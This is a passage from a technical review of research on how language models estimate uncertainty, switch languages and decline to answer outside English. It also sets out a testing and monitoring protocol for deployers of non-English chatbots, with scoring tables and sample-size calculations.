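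The language a model reasons in may matter more than any of this. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of estimating uncertainty on multiple-choice questions in 22 languages. Prompting models to reason in English about questions in low-resource languages substantially improved the estimates and closed the gap with high-resource languages. Methods based on token probabilities worked best in smaller models, and stated confidence worked best in larger ones.

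Alfarano and colleagues suggest that models largely understand questions in low-resource languages but struggle mainly to generate text in them. If so, switching languages in the reasoning trace could help a model recognise when to decline. However, they told models to reason in English, and a model that switches by itself halfway through may not benefit in the same way.

### When the model has misunderstood the question

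Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about understanding. The models they tested already reasoned mostly in English, whatever the language of the question. When the researchers started the reasoning trace with a reference English translation of the question, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PolyMath's low-difficulty problems rose from 29.3% to 88.0% in Swahili and from 69.9% to 87.7% in Telugu. Its accuracy in English stayed about the same.

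The two results can both be true. Alfarano and colleagues measured how well uncertainty scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and a model can misunderstand many questions while its scores still identify the ones it misunderstood. Kang and colleagues measured accuracy, and their baseline already included the benefit of reasoning in English. But the Swahili result makes it hard to believe that comprehension is largely intact in every low-resource language, at least in a model this small.

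Low confidence may not reveal that a model has misunderstood a question, because the model may be confident in its answer to a different question. Kang and colleagues tested whether software could detect misunderstood questions. They labelled a question as misunderstood if the model got it wrong without a translation and right with one. This label is noisy, because a model that has a 50% chance of solving a problem either way will fail without the translation and succeed with it a quarter of the time by luck.

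The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of misunderstood questions caught and the share of understood questions passed. The baseline guesses at random, using each language's rate of misunderstanding.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, science and maths exams | gpt-oss-20b, maths | gpt-oss-20b, science and maths exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 66.2% | 55.4% | 53.4% | 50.5% |
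| Asking the model if it understood | 61.6% | 59.3% | 50.7% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini reading the trace | 71.7% | 55.6% | 51.9% | 51.1% |
| Average token probability in the trace | 77.8% | 64.4% | 70.1% | 52.2% |
| Probe on the activations | 85.5% | 77.3% | 75.4% | 60.1% |

On the maths problems, asking the model whether it had understood a question was a worse way to detect misunderstanding than guessing from the question's language alone. The model's token probabilities were much more informative, and its activations were more informative still. So a model can have a signal that it has misunderstood a Swahili question and still answer yes when asked whether it understood.

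Kang and colleagues used the probe to decide when to give Qwen3-4B an English translation. Translating 19.3% of the questions this way raised average accuracy on the maths problems from 81.1% to 88.0%, compared with 89.4% when all of them were translated. The same probe could be used to decide when the model should decline, but translating is clearly better for the user when the model could solve the question in English.

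### Whether the signal affects the decision

The best account of how a model decides to decline comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traced the process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It describes the process in terms of features, patterns of activity that represent something recognisable, such as a familiar name:

1. A question to the assistant activates "can't answer" features by default.
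2. If the question contains a familiar name, "known entity" features also become active.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.
4. If the name is unfamiliar, nothing suppresses them, and the model declines.

The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model wrote that Batkin plays chess. Because the question stayed the same and only the internal signal changed, this is evidence that the signal affects whether the model declines.

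The mechanism can also explain some wrong answers, because familiarity with a name is a rough substitute for confidence in an answer. A name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model doesn't know the particular fact.

Anthropic's examples of this circuit are in English. The same paper found features that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares between English, French and Chinese, but it studied them in a task of finding a word's opposite. It did not test whether the model declines in the same way in other languages.

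*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) found a similar mechanism in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Strengthening one direction in the activations made the model refuse questions about people or films it knew, and strengthening another made it invent facts about ones it didn't know. The researchers found these directions in the base model, but the same directions also controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat tuning therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. If developers do most of that tuning in English, the connection could be weaker in other languages, but the researchers tested only English.

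A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, reports that some of these features are shared between languages and that steering them also has an effect in Arabic. In one Arabic example, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still worked on this wrong answer. A model could recognise a famous name in many languages but recall the facts about it in only a few. It would then answer wrongly where it should decline, which fits the low abstention rates and high error rates in the previous section. A model might also fail to recognise a name in Bengali script even though its training data covered the person in English, and so decline a question it could answer.

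Xiao and colleagues looked more directly for a gap between signal and behaviour. They gave models only the questions with false premises, first unchanged and then with a hint that the premise might be false. The table shows how often the models handled them correctly.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B with hint | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.6% | 41.5% | 58.5% | 72.1% |
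| Vietnamese | 19.7% | 44.2% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| Khmer | 8.2% | 11.6% | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| Lao | 0.7% | 2.0% | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The probes separated true from false premises in these languages far better than the models' answers did. The researchers conclude that models may underuse what they represent internally. The unprompted scores support this better than the improvement with hints does, because a model that rejected every premise after seeing the hint would also improve on this test. The researchers report no comparison on questions whose premises were true. In Lao, the 7B model may also have struggled to write a usable answer.

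### Whether the model puts its doubt into words

Even when a model expresses doubt while reasoning, the user may not see it. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026) gives an example from gpt-oss-20b. A family adopts 7 kittens, and then its two cats have kittens too. One cat has three times as many as the family adopted, and the other has 12, so the correct total is 7 + 21 + 12 = 40.

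The question was in Swahili, and the model repeatedly expressed uncertainty in its trace about what the words meant. In its final response, it calculated 3 × 12 = 36 instead of 3 × 7 = 21 and gave 55 as the total, with no sign of doubt.

Kang and Kim collected wrong answers to 1,250 easy maths problems in ten languages. GPT-5.5 judged that 358 of Qwen3-4B's 433 wrong answers showed a serious misunderstanding of the question, as did 59 of the 142 from gpt-oss-120b. In these cases, the reasoning trace often contained expressions of confusion, but the final response was confident. This may be the clearest case of abstention failing at the last step, since the doubt was already written in the trace.

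When a model does express doubt in its answer, the words may come from the conventions of its training text. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model entirely on Classical Chinese, the literary language used in China until the early twentieth century. They gave it no further training as an assistant. They then measured its perplexity on descriptions of real and invented historical events:

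perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(tokenᵢ))

N is the number of tokens in the text. A perplexity of 31 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity averaged 31.3 for real events and 74.7 for invented ones. It was highest, at 132.8, when a real event had an invented detail, such as a poet who passed the imperial examination and then presented the art of flying. Invented history was therefore less predictable to the model, but the model may have learned little more than which names and phrases occur together, since the phrase for one invented campaign never appeared in its training text.

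The model hedged less on unfamiliar questions, using phrases such as "I do not know" in 3.5% of responses, compared with 8.3% for familiar ones. In Classical Chinese texts, officials often open with a formula like "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. The model learned to use the formula with the kind of question it accompanies in those texts. The difference is suggestive at best, because it comes from seven snapshots of one training run and a very small set of questions.

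Chen and colleagues argue that a model won't learn to say it doesn't know without explicit training. Consistent with this, they found no useful hedging in English or Japanese models that had not been trained as assistants, but they did not train any of these models to hedge and compare the results. The findings are also weak evidence about modern assistants, because developers train those to decline.

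Even in such assistants, hedging seems to depend on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompts contained ten example answers, half expressing certainty and half uncertainty, so that the models would include such expressions in their own answers.

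GPT-4o was about equally accurate in Japanese (77.1%) and Mandarin (75.8%), but 59% of its Japanese answers had weak wording, such as "I think", while 80% of its Mandarin answers had strong wording. The difference in accuracy is too small to explain this contrast. Linguists also describe Japanese speakers as tending to hedge more than Mandarin speakers.

Strong wording was also less reliable outside English. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin. The average error rate for strongly worded answers across the five languages was 15% for GPT-4o, 39% for Llama 3.1 70B and 49% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama models were about as accurate with strong wording as with weak wording, so their hedging barely indicated whether an answer was correct.

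Readers also interpret hedges differently across languages. Rathi and colleagues asked bilingual people to imagine asking an AI system hard geography questions. Participants saw the start of an answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. They were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. The extra hedging in Japanese therefore didn't protect users from wrong answers, apparently because they treated it as ordinary politeness. A clear statement that the model can't answer may be safer than a hedge, but the study did not test this.

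### Methods that add abstention

If models don't reliably act on their own signals, a developer can add a step that does. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) introduced an early method that needs only prompts:

1. The model answers the question.
2. The software asks the same model to review the answer and write a paragraph on whether it is correct. It does this three times, each time in a different language related to that of the question.
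3. The model reads the question, its answer and the three reviews. The prompt then asks, "Based on the feedback, is the proposed answer True or False?" If the model replies "False", the system abstains.

The researchers chose the languages by comparing six properties, including grammar, sounds, geography and ancestry. Their printed formula for distance actually measures similarity, presumably by mistake, so choosing the smallest values would select the least related languages. Reviews in several languages could reveal an error that a review in one would miss, because a model may have learned different facts from text in each language.

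The method's score is its abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the system either answered correctly or declined to answer when it would have been wrong. The table shows the averages for seven low-resource languages on a translated version of MMLU.

| Language of the reviews | Aya-13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the question | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| English | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Three random languages | 58.3% | 63.1% |
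| Three related languages | 63.5% | 67.8% |

Related languages gave the best results with both models, and the paper reports gains of up to 9.2% over earlier methods in low-resource languages. One of those methods asks the model for its confidence. With Aya-13B, that method's abstain accuracy fell from 61.3% in high-resource languages to 48.6% in low-resource ones, where the model gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

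Abstain accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model is right. A model that gets 35% of questions right would score 65% by declining every question, but it would be useless. Comparing scores between review languages is more informative than the scores themselves, because the model and questions stay the same.

Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, tried to prevent bad reviews from misleading the model. The software asks the model three times whether its answer is right without any review, and three times with a review in each language. It converts the replies into probabilities and compares two distances:

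direct effect = JSD(replies without reviews, an even split)

review effect = JSD(replies with reviews, replies without reviews)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two distributions are. If the review effect is larger than the direct effect in at least one language, the system takes a majority vote over all the replies with reviews. Otherwise, it takes the vote over the replies without reviews.

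Suppose the model labels its answer correct in all three replies without a review, which the method converts to a probability of 0.73. With reviews in one language, it labels the answer correct in only one of three replies, which converts to 0.42. Because 0.42 is further from 0.73 than 0.5 is, the system follows the reviews and declines to answer. If two of the three replies with reviews had labeled the answer correct, the probability would be 0.58. The system would then ignore the reviews and answer, but following the majority of those replies would also have led it to answer.

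The published rule always gives the same decisions as a plain majority vote over the replies with reviews, so the causal calculation doesn't affect the outcome. When the majority with reviews disagrees with the majority without them, the even split lies between the two, so the review effect is always larger and the system uses the majority with reviews. When the majorities agree, it makes no difference which one the system uses. The same reasoning holds for several languages together.

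The voting itself may still help. With GPT-4o, the multilingual version by Sun and colleagues reached an abstain accuracy of 73.8% on translated MMLU questions, compared with 72.5% for the method of Feng and colleagues. On a test of common sense, the scores were 75.4% and 73.0%. With ChatGPT, however, an older method scored 59.5% on the common-sense test, compared with 58.3% for the multilingual version.

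Training can connect the signal to an action more directly. Kang and Kim trained Qwen3 models to call a translator when they were unlikely to understand a question. For each question, they first estimated whether translation helped by comparing four attempts with it and four without. Wrong answers received no reward, and right answers received 1, with 0.1 added if the model called the translator on a question where translation helped substantially, or 0.1 subtracted if the call was unnecessary.

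The trained Qwen3-4B scored 78.3 out of 100 at deciding when to translate. The original model scored 49.6 when asked whether it had understood. The trained model used the translator mostly for low-resource languages, including Yoruba and Zulu, which were not in its training data. A similar reward could teach a model to abstain, although the researchers did not try this.

### Has low confidence been shown to cause abstention?

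In English, changing how familiar a name appears to Claude 3.5 Haiku or Gemma 2 2B changes whether the model declines to answer. This is good evidence that familiarity with a name affects declining, but familiarity with a name is narrower than confidence in an answer.

Developers can use low confidence to make models abstain in other languages, but nobody has shown that it normally makes them decline. The probes and review methods all rely on something a developer adds, and they would help little if models already declined whenever their confidence was low. The Arabic steering result suggests that the English mechanism may partly carry over. To show that it does, researchers would need to change the signal on questions in a language such as Swahili and count how often the model then declines.

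## How to test a non-English deployment

An organisation that runs a chatbot in Bengali can measure language switching and abstention without access to the model's internals. It needs a further experiment to test whether low confidence causes either one.

### Choosing the questions

Most of the test should consist of questions asked in both English and Bengali. Native speakers should check that the Bengali versions sound natural and mean the same as the English ones. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe a test that government AI institutes ran jointly on two open models in ten languages. They recommend adapting names and cultural references to each language, because an English name left in a translated prompt makes it a mixed-language prompt. Mixing languages in the prompt could by itself cause the model to switch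 languages.

The questions should cover at least three levels of difficulty, with similar subjects, lengths and amounts of notation across levels. The tester can set the levels by how often other models get the Bengali versions wrong. English error rates are a poor substitute because translation often changes a question's difficulty.

A test made only of translations may also miss problems a system has with the way people really write. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested three commercial services that classify a user's request and give a probability for each option. Software can handle a request automatically if the top probability is at least 0.9, and otherwise pass it to a person. They compared 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages with human translations into English. Among requests that a service classified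 correctly in both versions, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 25.0 to 33.4 percentage points. The gap was only 8.6 to 11.7 points for requests translated from English into 50 other languages. The two sets cover different languages, so translation may not explain the difference, but the difference is still a good reason to include some questions originally written in Bengali.

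The last group should contain questions the model ought to decline, such as who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. Native speakers can invent names that sound natural in Bengali, then search in both languages to check that nothing real has the same name. Each question about an invented item needs a matching question, with the same wording, about something real. Otherwise, a chatbot that declined everything would get a perfect score. *More Capable, Less Faithful* used a similar design in maths, with 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants made by removing or contradicting essential information.

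The tester should run all of this on the system that users get, with the same model version, system prompt, temperature and search tools.

### Scoring language and outcome separately

Each reply needs one label for its language (expected, mixed or other) and one for its outcome (right, wrong or declined), which gives nine combinations. The table shows invented results for two Bengali chatbots on the same 400 hard questions.

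| Language of the reply | A: right | A: wrong | A: declined | B: right | B: wrong | B: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 190 | 140 | 36 | 60 | 120 | 10 |
| Mixed | 6 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| English | 4 | 12 | 2 | 120 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 160 | 40 | 200 | 160 | 40 |

Both chatbots have an accuracy of 50% and decline 10% of the questions. But A answers 47.5% of the questions correctly and entirely in Bengali, while B does so for only 15%. Also, 30 of B's 40 refusals are in English, so software that looks for Bengali phrases such as "I don't know" would report a refusal rate of 2.5% instead of 10%.

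The cells also give some evidence about whether models switch to English because they don't know the answer. B is right 86% of the time when it answers in English, compared with 33% in Bengali. If the explanation held for B, we would expect its English answers to be worse. A's English answers are mostly wrong, which fits the explanation better, but there are only 16 of them. A separate table for each difficulty level would show which cells grow as questions get harder.

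*BHRAM-IL* (2025), a test of factual errors in Indian languages, uses a simpler scheme. It counts any reply in the wrong language as a language error and records factual errors only among the rest, so a false reply in English counts only as a language error. *BHRAM-IL* partly makes up for this with a second score, which compares each wrong-language reply with a reference answer in the language of the reply. Chatbot B's second score would be much higher than its first, showing that many of its answers were right but in English.

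Testers also have to decide what counts as declining. A reply such as "probably 1971, but I'm not certain" could count as an abstention under *AbstentionBench*, which includes replies that communicate uncertainty, but not under *HealMed*, where a refusal has to contain no substantive information. The simplest solution is to score such a reply as an answer and record the hedge separately. Safety refusals also need their own label, or a cautious policy on medical questions could look like low confidence.

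### Abstain accuracy

Feng and colleagues combine answers and abstentions in one score:

abstain accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

TP is the number of questions the model declined and would have answered incorrectly, and TN is the number it answered correctly. FP is the number it declined but would have answered correctly, and FN is the number it answered incorrectly. A wrong answer and an unnecessary refusal therefore lower the score by the same amount.

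To calculate chatbot A's abstain accuracy, the tester has to ask the 40 declined questions again and tell the model to give its best guess. If 8 guesses are right and 32 are wrong, abstain accuracy is (32 + 200) / 400, or 58%.

A more cautious version of A might decline 80 more questions, half of which it would have answered correctly. It would then give 120 wrong answers instead of 160 and 160 right ones instead of 200, but its abstain accuracy would still be 58%. The cautious version is probably better for questions about medicine doses and probably worse for a quiz. Abstain accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, and it also ignores the language of the reply, so it should accompany the nine-cell table rather than replace it.

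### Errors in detecting the language

Language-identification software is unreliable on short text, lists, code and equations, so Marchisio and colleagues left out prompts that call for any of these. But one-word answers are the easiest to score as right or wrong. For these, a tester can check the answer's script instead. This easily distinguishes Bengali from English, but not Spanish from English. Replies that are only a number or a formula have no language, so the tester should count them separately.

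Native speakers need to agree on a rule for names and technical terms before the test. Choo and colleagues tested their models under two rules, one that treated English words as neutral and one that counted them all as errors. They warn that penalising every English word could make a model less accurate, because English words often keep the meaning precise.

Labelling every word automatically is also risky. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) used several tools to identify the language of individual words, with an average accuracy of 93.3%. If the errors were independent, only about 3% of 50-word replies written entirely in Bengali would have every word labelled correctly. Longer stretches of text are easier to identify. Ukarapol and colleagues measured errors by token, by line and over the whole response, and a tester can combine the last two. A reply can be counted as in another language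 if the software identifies the whole text as another language. It can be counted as mixed if the software identifies the whole text as the expected language but at least one line as another.

A language-identification program can miss a switch between related languages. If it labels both Cantonese and Mandarin as Chinese, it would pass every Mandarin reply to a Cantonese prompt. In the joint test by Vij and colleagues, one model answered Cantonese prompts entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time, and the other did so 43% of the time. The first model answered entirely in English 50% of the time, and the second 3%.

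Detectors also cover very different numbers of languages. *CommonLID* (2026) lists eight detectors, which cover from 99 to 1,868 languages. A detector that covers more languages isn't always more reliable, and *OpenLID-v3* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its detector dropped three problematic languages and merged some related varieties under a shared label. The tester should therefore first try the detector on real text in the target language and its closest relatives.

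Even a good detector produces many false alarms when switching is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are in the wrong language, and the detector finds them all but also flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 69 replies, 49 of them in the right language. Native speakers should read every flagged reply, along with a random sample of the others to find missed switches. They should do this at each level of question difficulty, because replies to hard questions may contain more names and formulas, and the false alarms these trigger could look like a rise in switching.

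### Errors in scoring the outcome

Scoring software could record a reply that stops before reaching an answer as a refusal. Vij and colleagues found several replies that broke off abruptly. Replies are more likely to be cut off on hard questions, which need longer reasoning, and in languages that need more tokens for the same text, as the African languages in Grimbly's tests do. A token limit that works in English may cut off the same answer in Swahili. The tester should record whether each reply reached the limit and keep unfinished replies out of the nine cells.

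Automated judges can miss refusals too. In the joint test, a language model judge failed to recognise refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start of the reply. Farsi refusals often began with an explanation, and some offered an alternative without stating a refusal. The judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the labels in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. These disagreement rates are large enough to hide a change of a few percentage points in abstention, though they may differ for factual questions because the tests used harmful requests.

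### Stray words

The line-level pass rate misses single foreign words in a line that is otherwise in the right language. Marchisio and colleagues add a word-level pass rate:

WPR = (R − E − W) / (R − E)

R is the number of responses, E is the number with a line in the wrong language, and W is the number of remaining responses with a stray word. The harmonic mean combines this with the line-level pass rate, LPR:

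LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

The language confusion pass rate (LCPR) is useful when either LPR or WPR is very low. If only 1 of 100 responses that should be in Arabic is in Arabic, and it has no stray words, WPR is 100%, but LPR is 1% and LCPR is about 2%.

LCPR can be higher than the share of clean responses. Suppose 90 of 100 responses pass the line check and 81 of those 90 have no stray words. Both pass rates are 90%, so LCPR is also 90%, but only 81% of the responses are clean. That share is the product of the two pass rates, and it is easier to explain to the people who run the chatbot.

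### Users who mix languages

Some users write in two languages at once, so the tester has to decide which language they expect in return. Oh and colleagues built the OLA benchmark, released in January 2026, for Korean and English. Three native speakers judged which language the user would expect in reply to each prompt, and the researchers kept the prompts on which at least two agreed. The judges also rated how bad a reply in the other language would be, from trivial to critical, where critical meant they would reject it and ask again. For over 92% of the simpler prompts, they rated such a reply as worse than trivial.

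Five models replied in the expected language 60.9% to 85.8% of the time when a sentence in one language contained a phrase from another, and 57.9% to 68.0% of the time when the instruction and the attached text were in different languages. When the prompt named the expected language, all five used it almost every time. The models could therefore write in the expected language but often failed to select it, and a language setting that adds such an instruction to the prompt could prevent most of these errors.

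Explaining the rule in the system prompt worked less reliably. For English sentences with Korean phrases, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's pass rate from 21.7% to 96.5% but lowered Qwen 2.5's from 75.2% to 26.0%. Deployers should test such a rule on their own model before using it.

Oh and colleagues found that models tended to reply in the language of the prompt's last word. A test for users who mix Bengali and English should therefore include the same request twice, ending once in Bengali and once in English. Scoring also needs care, because a reply may introduce an English draft with a sentence in Korean. For editing tasks, Oh and colleagues removed such introductions before checking the language.

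### Testing whether low confidence is the cause

The test described so far can show that switching and abstention rise with difficulty, but not that low confidence causes the rise. No published study appears to have measured confidence, output language and abstention in the same runs. Grimbly comes close, with several measures of confidence in 16 African languages and an analysis of when a model should defer to a person. But its questions are multiple-choice, so each answer is a single letter, which can't show whether the model switched languages.

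A tester should measure confidence and language switching in separate runs. If a model switches to English partway through a reply, its token probabilities after that point describe English text, so they can't show how confident it was before the switch. To measure confidence, the tester can ask each question ten times with an instruction to answer in Bengali, group the answers by meaning and record how many agree. Multiple-choice questions are an alternative if the model ignores the instruction. The tester can then ask the same questions in new runs without the instruction and count how often the model switches to English or declines to answer.

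To compare what the model knows in each language, the tester also asks every question ten times in English. A question counts as known in a language if, say, at least eight of the ten answers are right. The three explanations in the table predict different rates of switching from Bengali to English.

| The model knows the answer | Low confidence in the Bengali answer causes switching | The model switches when it knows the answer only in English | English is a fixed habit |
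|---|---|---|---|
| In both languages | Rare | Rare | Same rate in every group |
| Only in English | Common | Common | Same rate in every group |
| In neither language | Common | Rare | Same rate in every group |

The last row is the most informative because it distinguishes a model that switches languages when its confidence is low from one that switches to a language it can answer better in. If low confidence also causes abstention, the model should decline to answer most often in that row. To show that one signal drives both switching and abstention, the tester would need to find that both become more common as agreement falls within a single row.

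Questions for the middle row are hard to find by guesswork. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for candidates in Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. They wrote 384 questions, such as who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films, and translated each into the other 11 languages. A missing article doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact in that language. Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over 65.0% of the facts it got right in the original language, so the tester still has to check each question on the model being deployed.

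Facts known only in English may also be more obscure, or involve more English names, than facts known in both languages. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in a model that had learned about certain entities only in English. In Persian, the model recalled 39.9% of the facts it knew in English. If those facts had simply been easier, the English base model should have had the same advantage on them, but it didn't. A deployer can check this more roughly by giving the same questions to a second model that knows the answers to different ones. If both models switch languages on the same questions, the content of those questions is probably the cause.

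**Raise confidence without changing the question.** The most direct test is to supply the answer. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant article, the share of questions it got right in both languages rose from 34.5% to 94.3%. For the causal test, each Bengali question needs three versions:

1. The question alone.
2. The question after a short Bengali passage that contains the answer.
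3. The question after a Bengali passage of the same length that doesn't answer it.

The comparison between the second and third versions matters most. If the model switches languages less often and declines less often only when it has the answer, then knowing the answer affects both behaviours. The passages have to be in Bengali because Li and colleagues found that documents in another language can cause switching by themselves.

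The passage in the third version should also use the answer word, but in another role. For a question about the capital of France, it might mention that a painter once lived in Paris. Otherwise, only the second version would show the model how to spell Paris in Bengali, which could reduce uncertainty about the next token without changing the model's confidence in the answer. The tester should repeat the agreement measurement for all three versions to confirm that only the passage that states the answer raised confidence.

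### What to hold constant

The system prompt, temperature and amount of notation should be the same in every group. *LinguaMap* found that English instructions around a question can make a model reply in the user's language much less often. Running the test once with a Bengali system prompt and once with an English one would show whether confidence has the same effect under both. Repeating it at temperature 0 would show which switches remain without random sampling.

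Reply length is harder to control, because a model may write longer replies when its confidence is low, which gives it more chances to switch languages. Comparing only replies of equal length could remove part of the effect being tested. It is better to keep the prompts the same length and report switching both over the whole reply and within an opening span, such as the first 50 words.

Adjusting for difficulty afterwards is a poor substitute for changing confidence on the same question, because reasonable adjustments can give very different answers about whether confidence is worse outside English. Grimbly measured how well token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, a gap of about 0.22. The gap nearly disappeared when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy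 matched, but it was still about 0.16 when Grimbly compared questions of equal English difficulty.

### How many questions the test needs

Switching can be rare, so a small test will often miss a real increase. To compare two groups of different questions at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

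where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of switching. Detecting a rise from 2% on easy questions to 6% on hard ones takes 7.84 × 0.076 / 0.0016, or about 370 questions per group. A rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 per group, and a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200. The causal test is therefore much cheaper on a model that switches often.

Even if a model never switches language in 300 independent runs, a true switch rate near 1% is still plausible. If the rate were p, the chance of seeing no switches would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. At that rate, a chatbot that sends 100,000 replies a day could send about 1,000 of them in the wrong language.

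Repeating the same questions helps less than adding new ones. With k runs of each question and a correlation of ρ between those runs, the number of independent replies is roughly

total replies / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

If ρ, the correlation between replies to the same question, is 0.5, running 100 questions four times each gives 400 replies but only as much information as 160 independent ones. Repeats are still useful for finding questions on which the model switches language only some of the time. Vij and colleagues mostly relied on one run per language but recommend several.

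Testing many languages makes false alarms more likely. If none of ten languages differs from English, there is still a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent tests at the 5% level will show a difference. Yao and colleagues avoided this by widening their intervals so that they were valid for all 50 comparisons with English jointly.

### What to monitor after release

The deployer should keep a fixed set of test questions and rerun it after every change to the model, system prompt, compression or search tool, because any of these can change the rate of switching. In live conversations, it should track the nine cells separately for each language, using a random sample that native speakers have checked. Repeated requests that add "in Bengali, please" are an early sign of trouble that is easy to detect, although some users will leave instead of asking again.

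If software uses a confidence threshold to decide which answers a person should check, operators should also monitor the share of requests it handles automatically in each language. In an example from Yao and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly recognised a request for the time in both English and Swahili. It gave its answer a probability of 0.98 in English and 0.52 in Swahili, so a threshold of 0.9 would send only the Swahili request to a person. Overall, the threshold let the software handle 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. In every language and service, at most 8.2% of the automatically handled requests were wrong, so an operator who monitored only errors could miss the difference in automation between languages.

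A threshold chosen on English data can also let through too many errors in other languages. *XDecideBench* (2026) set thresholds to keep errors in English near 5%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, six models had error rates of 7.8% to 12.4% in German and French. On a test of classifying requests, errors stayed near the target, but one model handled only 10.8% of Swahili requests, compared with 46.8% of English ones.

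Setting a threshold for each language controls errors but may leave few answers. Grimbly calculated that models held to their English error rate could answer only 7.6% of the questions in African languages on one benchmark. If their confidence had ranked the same answers perfectly, they could have answered 50.8%. Recalibration didn't help, because it changed the confidence numbers without changing their order. Yao and colleagues got better results by translating each request into English before classifying it. This reduced the gap with English at the 0.9 threshold to 0.8–1.4 points, though English kept a lead when each language had its own threshold.

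Deployers can also use the nine-cell table to decide what to do with English replies. For chatbot B, translating them accurately into Bengali would give users 120 more right answers they could read and 20 more wrong ones. That is much better than blocking the replies, at least until the deployer can fix the cause, perhaps by tuning the last layers or adding a Language Confusion Gate. For chatbot A, translation would add 4 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so declining in Bengali would be better.

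When translation isn't available, an English answer is better than none if the user reads English and the answer is likely to be right. If the user might misread the answer and act on it, as with instructions for taking a medicine, giving it can do more harm than not answering. In that case, the chatbot should say in Bengali that it can't answer reliably in that language, and offer the English text or a person who can help.
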